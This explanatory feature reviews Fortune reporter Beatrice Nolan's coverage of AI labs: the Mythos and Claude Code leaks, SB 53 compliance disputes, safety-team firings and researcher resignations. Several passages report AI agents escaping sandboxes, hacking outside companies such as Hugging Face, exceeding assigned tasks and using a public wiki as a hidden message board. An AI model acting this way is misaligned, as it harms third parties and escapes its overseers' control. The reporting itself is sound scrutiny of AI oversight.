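# Beatrice Nolan's reporting on AI labs and AI safety at Fortune

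## Who Beatrice Nolan is and what the reporting covers

Beatrice Nolan is a senior AI reporter at the American business magazine Fortune and works from its London office. Nolan covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the disputes over whether those companies can keep the systems safe. Nolan's Fortune author page lists an English degree from the University of York and previous technology reporting at Business Insider. Nolan also co-writes Fortune's AI newsletter, Eye on AI, and co-hosts the video podcast Fortune AI Weekly with Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor.

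The biography has no dates, but Nolan's Fortune bylines go back at least to 14 January 2025. Two of her articles from that week had nothing to do with AI. The one on 14 January reported that TikTok had dismissed talk of a sale to Elon Musk as "pure fiction". The one on 16 January, listed on Fortune's *Elon Musk* topic page, was about a million-dollar bet on Covid cases that the writer Sam Harris says Musk made and then resented losing.

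Fortune still introduced Nolan as a tech reporter in August 2026, but by late September it had changed the title to senior AI reporter. Nearly all of Nolan's work had already been about AI for many months.

### The companies and the vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's company, also build large models but come up less often in Nolan's articles.

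OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it, Robison (2023) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. The company rehired him within days, more than a year before Nolan's first Fortune articles.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the system's failure to do so. On 4 March 2025, Fortune published a story by Nolan about a strange case of misalignment. After researchers trained models to write flawed computer code, the models' output began to include support for the Nazis and arguments that AI should enslave humans.

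An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A chatbot that goes wrong usually just gives a bad answer, but an agent can act on other people's computers, and in the summer of 2026 several did. Nolan (2026), in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind*, reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for running tests, and worked through the company's infrastructure until they reached the internet. They then attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. OpenAI took at least a week to notice that they had got out.

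Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked three companies in April without its knowledge, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another firm. Both companies blamed Irregular, the security firm running the tests, for mistakenly leaving the models with internet access. Irregular wants people to treat these cases separately from OpenAI's. It has a point, because an agent that uses a connection left open by accident has shown less than one that breaks through a barrier, though it has still attacked someone.

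A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report a lab publishes with a new model, covering the model's abilities, tests and risks. Labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Reporters and other outsiders can sometimes compare the two to check whether a lab kept its promises.

### How the beat changed

Nolan was not an AI safety specialist when she joined Fortune. In her first months she mostly covered the week's technology and business news, and in early 2025 much of that was about Musk, who was then leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Her author archive shows fifteen articles per page, and the table sorts six of those pages by headline topic.

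| Period | Articles about AI, out of 15 | Subjects of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January to 10 February 2025 | 5 | DOGE and the foreign aid agency USAID, Uber, Citi, iPhone sales, a lawsuit against Meta, an airline collision |
| 18 February to 4 March 2025 | 7 | Quantum computing, DOGE, USAID, Starlink, Apple's diversity policy, bonuses at Meta |
| 1 to 16 May 2025 | 9 | Uber, Apple, a blood-testing startup, Mark Zuckerberg's management, Musk at the White House |
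| 7 April to 19 May 2026 | 15 | None |
| 8 to 30 June 2026 | 14 | The Chinese carmaker BYD |
| 7 September to 1 October 2026 | 15 | None |

A few of these classifications are debatable. For example, the May 2025 figure includes an article on the wealth of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a deal to sell chips to Saudi Arabia. Reclassifying one or two articles would not change the direction of the trend.

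Most of the change seems to have come in the second half of 2025. In July, Fortune was publishing Nolan's stories on AI use at universities and on Isomorphic Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By October, the subjects Fortune listed included research on how a small amount of bad data can corrupt a large model. In March 2026, Fortune published a magazine piece by Nolan on what AI requires of chief executives and a story about an AI agent that destroyed a programmer's database.

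The AI coverage itself also shifted toward safety, and for anyone interested in that subject this is the larger change. The AI stories Fortune carried in May 2025 included one about a student who wanted her tuition fees back because a professor had used ChatGPT, and another about a Coca-Cola advertising campaign that credited a famous author with a book that does not exist. Of the fifteen articles in the list that ends on 1 October 2026, about eleven deal with safety, regulation or dissent inside the labs. Their material includes a leaked share prospectus, a researcher's resignation and outside investigators' reports on OpenAI's agents. The other four are business stories, on subjects such as a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

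It is hard to tell from headlines how much of this was Nolan's choice, since a general technology reporter would also have followed the big stories of the time, DOGE in February 2025 and escaped agents in September 2026. But Nolan's interest in safety goes back to the beginning. On 28 January 2025, two weeks after the TikTok story, Nolan reported that another OpenAI researcher had quit and called the labs' race a "very risky gamble".

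According to Fortune's biography, Nolan's coverage focuses on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but of the September headlines, seven mention Anthropic, five mention OpenAI, and none mentions Google DeepMind. Nolan covered DeepMind more in the spring, when Fortune ran a story on its British staff voting to unionise over military contracts, but the same page has four headlines about Mythos, the Anthropic model that first became known through a leak. Anthropic also dominates the June coverage, with three articles on the White House's move to shut Mythos down, one of them written with Sebastian Herrera.

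Nolan often shares bylines on the bigger stories. Four of the fifteen articles in the September list have a second author who shares credit for the reporting, Emily Forlini on three and Kahn on one. On 5 December 2026, Nolan's archive ran to 26 pages, or between 376 and 390 articles in not quite two years. That is just under four a week, so many must be quick accounts of the day's news.

### Eye on AI: where Nolan draws conclusions

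Kahn is the newsletter's lead author, according to Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* page, but he does not write all of it. Fortune's *Eye on AI* page shows thirteen issues between 21 May and 2 July 2026, two a week. Kahn wrote six, Nolan six and their colleague Sharon Goldman one. An issue opens with a greeting and an essay, followed by links and short summaries of other news.

In the essay, Nolan writes in the first person and passes judgement. Fortune's headlines roughly reflect how this differs from her news stories. Headlines on the news stories often name whoever is making the claim ("researchers say", "AI watchdog says"), while those on the newsletters tend to present the claim as true, for instance that chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready. But a news headline can also pass judgement, as one did in September 2026 with the remark that OpenAI "stayed quiet" for weeks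 about its agents' use of a German website. *Anthropic plans to add an invisible mark to AI text* (Nolan, 2026) is a more typical news story, about the company's plan to put a machine-readable signal into the text its new models write.

The issue of 16 April 2026 contains the most of Nolan's own opinion. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house the previous Friday, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters an hour later. Police made two more arrests on Sunday after a gunshot near the property, though it was unclear whether the shot was connected to Altman. Some people online blamed "AI doomers", people who think AI could wipe out humanity. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) granted that the accused man had a manifesto warning of extinction, but argued that a milder and much broader hostility to AI had been building for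 years.

Nolan had good evidence that discontent with AI was widespread. An NBC News poll in March found that 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Only the Democratic Party and Iran rated worse in the poll. Gallup found that excitement about AI among Generation Z had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%. Local opposition had blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects, worth a combined $98 billion, between April and June 2025.

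Nolan's own view was that the hostility is partly "a messaging problem" that the labs often contribute to. Executives have spent years telling the public that their product could help people build bioweapons, put masses of people out of work and perhaps end the human race. Nolan could hardly think of another consumer product whose makers talk this way, and suggested that fear also works as marketing, though fear of Mythos might be justified. The labs had also done a poor job of showing ordinary people what AI is good for. Until they do better, Nolan concluded, the gap between what the industry thinks it is building and what the public thinks it is getting will widen.

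The argument is reasonable but incomplete. The polls show that many people dislike AI, but not that the labs' warnings are the reason. Gallup attributed young people's anger to the loss of entry-level jobs, and people can object to a data centre because of their electricity bill without having heard a chief executive's views on extinction. Nolan lists these other causes fairly and notes that some early estimates of data centres' water use were probably too high, but does not try to estimate how much each cause contributes. The best support for the theory that the labs' messaging is to blame is a post by an anonymous X user, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who accused the labs of squandering public trust to score minor points against each other.

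The link between the wider mood and the violence is even weaker. The issue reports that the accused man was motivated by fear of extinction, which fits the "doomer" explanation that Nolan was trying to widen. OpenAI had also told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place the previous November, after a man threatened to attack them. That earlier threat makes the Molotov cocktail attack look less isolated, but it doesn't link the attack to the mood measured in opinion polls.

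Nolan stays closer to her evidence in the August issue, which recounts the agents' hacks. It mainly covers a review by Guidelight, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler. Guidelight examined what Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published to see whether each company tracks what its models do, tests its warning systems, and can block or shut down a misbehaving model. No company had all of this fully in place. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, Google had the most detailed plans, and Meta and xAI were well behind. All five were better at noticing bad behaviour than at preventing or containing it.

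Adler, who runs the group that did the scoring, offered Nolan the opinion that "a tragedy is sadly predictable" unless companies take prevention seriously. Nolan also reported the review's main weakness, which is that Guidelight saw only public documents, so a low score can mean that a company has poor safeguards or that it says little about them. Fortune's page title describes the labs' safety systems as "falling behind", which is more than a review of public documents can show. The article's headline is better because it says only that it is "less clear" that the labs know how to stop dangerous behaviour.

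The newsletter also carries original interviews. For the issue of 17 September 2026, Nolan spoke to Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who wants regulation but objects to a handful of labs writing the rules for technology they build. Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, calls the dispute a "culture war" and puts Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on one side and Zuckerberg and Huang on the other. Pineau belongs to neither camp, and the issue covers Cohere's position at some length.

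## Stories built on documents: leaks, filings and safety reports

On the evening of 26 March 2026, Fortune published two exclusives by Nolan, two minutes apart, about files that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. One of the files was a draft blog post about Mythos, a model the company had not yet announced.

### The Mythos leak

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explained how the files leaked. Anthropic ran its blog on a content management system, software that stores and publishes web pages. Anything staff uploaded became public unless someone set it to private. Visitors to the blog would not have come across the drafts, but the store behind it required no login, so anyone with the technical knowledge could list its files and open them.

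Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, both found and reviewed material from the store. Pauwels, whom Fortune had asked to assess it, counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its site. Most were leftovers such as banners and logos, but the files also included an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a PDF about a private retreat for European chief executives at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, where guests would try unreleased Claude features.

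Fortune told Anthropic about the problem that Thursday, and the company closed off access before the stories ran. A spokesperson blamed "human error" in configuring the system and described the files as early drafts that involved no customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. The spokesperson also said no Anthropic AI tool was at fault, a relevant point because Anthropic has boasted of automating much of its own software development with Claude. Nolan pointed out that tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also make forgotten files much easier for outsiders to find.

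*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) covers the draft post itself. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos by far its most powerful model and introduced "Capybara", a new tier above Opus, which had been its largest. The two names seem to refer to the same model. According to the draft, the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

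The most alarming claims were about hacking. Anthropic wrote that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that similar models would follow, with the ability to exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company therefore planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their code.

Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that the model existed, that early customers were testing it and that it was "a step change". On hacking, the spokesperson claimed only "meaningful advances", which is much weaker than what the draft said. The leak proved that Anthropic had a new model and had written these claims about it, but it was poor evidence that the claims were true. The draft was a product announcement, so Anthropic had an incentive to make the model sound formidable.

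Later events supported much of the draft, starting with the release plan. On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, later described a test that month in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the task and found a way to reach the wider internet.

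The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. The draft was right about exploitation, but its broader claim about "cyber capabilities" remains partly unproven. A seven-month lead is large in this industry, though the existing trend would have reached the same point by about November.

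On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release ended the head start that Anthropic had promised defenders in the draft, after nine weeks.

### Claude Code and the share prospectus

Five days after the Mythos stories, Anthropic had another leak. It had uploaded Claude Code's original source code to NPM, a platform where developers share software, instead of just the finished version that computers run. The leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, acknowledged that a post on X had made the leak public first.

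Nolan considered this leak potentially more damaging than the first, with good reason. The draft post only contained Anthropic's description of a product, while this leak exposed a large part of an actual product. It included the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits what it does. Competitors could copy the harness, and attackers could study it for ways around the safeguards. The leak did not include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves.

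Anthropic again blamed human error and said the incident was "not a security breach". Paz, whom Fortune consulted again, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this, and Fortune updated the article with further comment from the company and technical clarifications from one of the sources. The code can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show how the release went wrong. Anthropic had already exposed an early version of the same tool's code in February 2025.

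The third Anthropic leak was its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, Reuters and the Financial Times both published details late on Monday 28 September 2026. It is unclear which was first. The next morning, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, summarised Reuters' report and credited it, so her article adds no independent confirmation.

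Anthropic had prepared the leaked version in June. It showed revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, roughly twelve times the previous year's figure, and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion. The company had spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year and had committed to spending another $518 billion. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue.

Nolan's opening paragraph gives a much bigger loss, describing Anthropic as "burning cash" and losing $42 billion in the year. This is misleading because, as Deutscher explained, $34 billion of that was an accounting charge related to the money Anthropic had raised from investors. The operating loss, which Nolan gives in the next paragraph, is a much better guide to what the business cost to run, but the article never explains why the two figures differ so much.

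Fortune's headline also mentioned "a fear that AI could end humanity". Anthropic did refer to existential risks in the document, but a prospectus has to list risks, and its risk section ran to at least 80 pages. Listing a danger there means that Anthropic thought it worth disclosing, but doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is. Nolan made a better point by comparing the warning with the company's conduct. Anthropic had been lobbying for a slowdown in AI development, yet it had launched a more powerful Opus model only the week before. Nolan had also written about Anthropic insiders' criticism of the company earlier that month.

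Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, confirmed part of the leak. *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's leasing deal with the chipmaker Broadcom at $161 billion, the same as in the leaked version. The total commitments look larger than in the leak. Kahn added up individual deals and got as much as $808 billion, but warned that the figures cover different periods and that Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Some of the increase may come from deals signed after June and some from the way Kahn counted.

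The finances, however, looked much healthier than in Nolan's article. Kahn found that by June 2026 Anthropic was earning more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing, and that its operations had generated $3.9 billion in free cash flow in six months. Its adjusted operating margin was 19%, though that excludes share-based pay and the cost of settling authors' copyright claims. Deutscher noted that the Financial Times had already reported some of the improvement in September, including second-quarter sales of $11.5 billion. Nolan's article covered Anthropic's 2025 in detail but left this out, so Fortune's readers learned too little about the company's condition as it prepared to sell shares. Even the public version of the filing was not final, as Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

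### Safety reports and SB 53

Other stories compare what a lab has published with what it promised to publish. These don't require leaks, but they do require a close reading of the documents, which a campaign group or watchdog has often done before the reporter.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other AI companies signed voluntary commitments that included being open about their models' abilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. On 29 August 2025, Fortune covered a complaint by 60 British lawmakers, who accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for a model card and no regulator enforces them, so the complaint had no official outcome.

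California soon made promises of this kind legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Nolan reported on it in Fortune the next day. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow those frameworks and not make misleading statements about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KQED, and the law protects whistleblowers.

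Under SB 53, unusually, each company writes most of the rules that bind it. It can choose a modest plan and change it later, but it has to follow whichever version is in force, which can be hard. The week the law was signed, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had published a safety policy in August and violated it almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The law had not yet taken effect, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

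In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the week before. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for rating dangers. The Midas Project said this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

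In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability to work independently for long periods. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only substitutes.

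Both admissions hurt OpenAI's case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy when an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Even if the wording was unclear, SB 53 lets companies amend their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have clarified it before the release and avoided the dispute. Instead it gave its interpretation in the safety report that came out with the model. None of this proves a violation, since a court might still accept OpenAI's reading.

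California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune changed the story on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and rewriting the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. The changes were sensible because the accuser was an advocacy group and nobody had ruled on the accusation. Fortune kept the statement that OpenAI "may have violated" the law in the opening sentence.

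The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it was using internally. The attack made their concern more credible, but it does not settle the February dispute because the agents ran on later, experimental models, not GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

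The Midas Project's next accusation was simpler and better supported. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier required particular precautions.

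*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 14 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major models since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards had a section matching any of the four categories. Anyone can check this by reading the cards, so it is much firmer evidence than an argument over the meaning of "in conjunction with".

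OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still its main approach and that the newer document showed how its existing practices fitted the regulations. OpenAI had tested the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The omission was awkward because Nolan had reported a week earlier that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

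OpenAI's answer does not explain why it promised tiers and then published none. One possible defence is that it assigned them privately, in which case the dispute would be over whether its framework or the law required it to publish them. Only a court can decide whether leaving a section out of a system card was illegal. The penalty would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so if each release counted as one, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

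Neither accusation has led to a published ruling under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still come up in the case.

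One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, is close to what the Midas Project had been saying since February. The California Attorney General also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported the state's claim that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

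The court has yet to test these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes of their own, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own rules.

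## Stories built on what people say: departures, warnings and policy disputes

Since January 2025, Nolan has been reporting researchers' reasons for quitting, mostly from the researchers' own posts on X. Those reasons are much harder to check than a lab's promises, which anyone can compare with a system card.

### OpenAI's critics in 2025

Steven Adler announced in a post on 27 January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late the previous year, after four years there. He had led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. Nolan (2025) covered the post the next morning in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Adler wrote that it was "a very risky gamble" to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. He wrote that no lab knew how to align AI, and that even a lab that wanted to be careful had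 to hurry because others could cut corners to catch up.

That argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on anything Adler saw inside OpenAI. The same article contains some support for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, and on the day of Adler's post Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response.

Nolan also listed earlier departures. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on those risks had left. The estimate, which was his alone, first appeared in Fortune in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), and Nolan used it again in March 2025.

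Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of misrepresenting why it had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Outsiders could partly check this complaint. OpenAI had withheld the model because it feared misuse, but a new company post on safety attributed that caution to an outdated assumption that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2, said the assumption had played no part. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that he feared the company was shifting the burden of proof by making past caution look foolish, so that staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could delay a launch.

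The public record supports Brundage's account of the sequence of events. OpenAI first gave some news outlets a demo of GPT-2, later released a partial version, and released the full model months after that. This is close to the "iterative deployment" that OpenAI recommended in the new post. It is harder to establish what OpenAI's staff believed about AGI in 2019, where Brundage's memory conflicts with the company's account. Brundage was hardly looking for reasons to condemn the post, since he praised most of it.

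Nolan also asked outside experts about the post. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that releasing models and learning from their use works best when each model differs only slightly from the last. He doubted this would hold for OpenAI. The company did not respond to Fortune.

In June, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) covered a long dossier on Altman's leadership and OpenAI's safety culture. Two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, had compiled it from legal complaints, press reports, open letters and social media posts. Nolan noted that much of it was already public. OpenAI did not respond this time either.

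The harshest remarks in the article came from the journalist Karen Hao's earlier reporting. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told staff in 2023 that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who both left OpenAI in 2020, had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". All three had worked closely with Altman, so their views deserve weight, but they had also gone on to found companies that compete with his. The dossier made these old accusations easier to find but added no support beyond the original reporting.

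### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Until September 2026, most public criticism of this kind concerned OpenAI. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long post that attacked both companies. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Two days later, Nolan (2026) quoted the post in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*: "Neither company is acting responsibly."

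Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The charge against Anthropic is more troubling because, if Coxon is right, its staff's fear of AI is part of the reason the company moves so fast, and making them more worried wouldn't slow it down.

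Two current Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with parts of the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that senior employees worried more than junior ones, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

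These replies make the Coxon story much stronger than the one about Adler. Hubinger and Marks work on the problem they were describing, and their employer was about to sell shares to the public, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate. They confirmed that senior people at Anthropic hold these fears and that the company has no reliable way to align a superintelligent system. In the posts Nolan quoted, though, neither said that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. As Anthropic employees, they also could not vouch for what Coxon said about attitudes at OpenAI.

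For comparison, Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called this close to Hubinger's number, but Hubinger's estimate is probably more pessimistic because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey figures have no deadline.

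The survey numbers are also not very reliable. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it got the higher figure. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers. The survey was four years old when Nolan cited it, so it can't reflect how researchers reacted to the summer's escaped agents.

Nolan also reported in the article that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the agents' hacks. But OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. That fits Coxon's description of a race better than worried posts do.

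### OpenAI fires three safety staff

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit it. Forlini (2026) set out both sides for Fortune in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

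OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him verbally, but never in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

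Wang gave a different reason, saying OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and said abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

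The three had their reputations to defend and OpenAI had an interest in denying retaliation, so neither side's account should settle the dispute. OpenAI could document some of the disputed facts. If Wang did ask for her access to be removed, for example, there should be a record of the request. Until the company publishes such records, outsiders can't tell whether it punished a breach of confidentiality or got rid of people who were too open with an auditor.

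### How much a resignation proves

One objection to stories like these is that the people who post are self-selected. Staff who are content with their lab's safety work rarely write a thread about it, and reporters would have little reason to cover one. Confidentiality rules also often keep departing staff from giving the details that would let anyone check their claims.

Some people who leave OpenAI also join competitors. Leike went to Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, and John Schulman, one of its co-founders, joined Murati's start-up, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A job at a rival gives someone a reason to criticize their old employer, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a person who really thought OpenAI was careless would also want to work somewhere else.

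The Coxon story is a good answer to the point about rivals, because Coxon criticised both of the labs that had employed him, and Hubinger and Marks hadn't left. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon was addressing a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

The best evidence that concern extends beyond a handful of malcontents is a letter from July, which Nolan cited in September. More than 1,300 lab employees, including some senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed it to ask for ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories are still a minority, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff, and their demand was milder than Coxon's. Someone could sign the letter to keep the option of slowing down without thinking that extinction is likely or that their own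 employer is reckless.

Corroboration helps least with the most important question, whether the fears are justified. Nolan reported in November that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. When such people agree about extinction, it may be partly because of who Anthropic hired. Their agreement is good evidence of the mood inside the company, but much weaker evidence of how likely disaster is.

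More specific claims are more credible. In May 2024 half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but never provided it. Nolan repeated this in the Brundage article. The claim concerns a specific promise and number, so OpenAI could refute it by publishing the figures.

The November article also drew on more than public posts. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five sources make this account more credible than one would, but readers can't judge the motives of people they can't identify. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision and was trying to create "a race to the top on safety".

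Adler, who appears again in that article, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the "most likely company to get everyone killed". Three months earlier, his own group, Guidelight, had ranked Anthropic's published safeguards among the best. Both could be true, since a company with strong safeguards might also be building the most dangerous systems. But the newer claim is second-hand and comes from unnamed researchers.

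### Warnings from the people in charge

Five days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei, published an essay with a plan for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) summarised it the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei said the matter was urgent because models were increasingly able to build their successors, which speeds up progress further, and because there had been a run of safety incidents, including some at Anthropic. He argued that even a couple of years at a slower pace would give researchers time to reduce the risk.

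Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab would give independent evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
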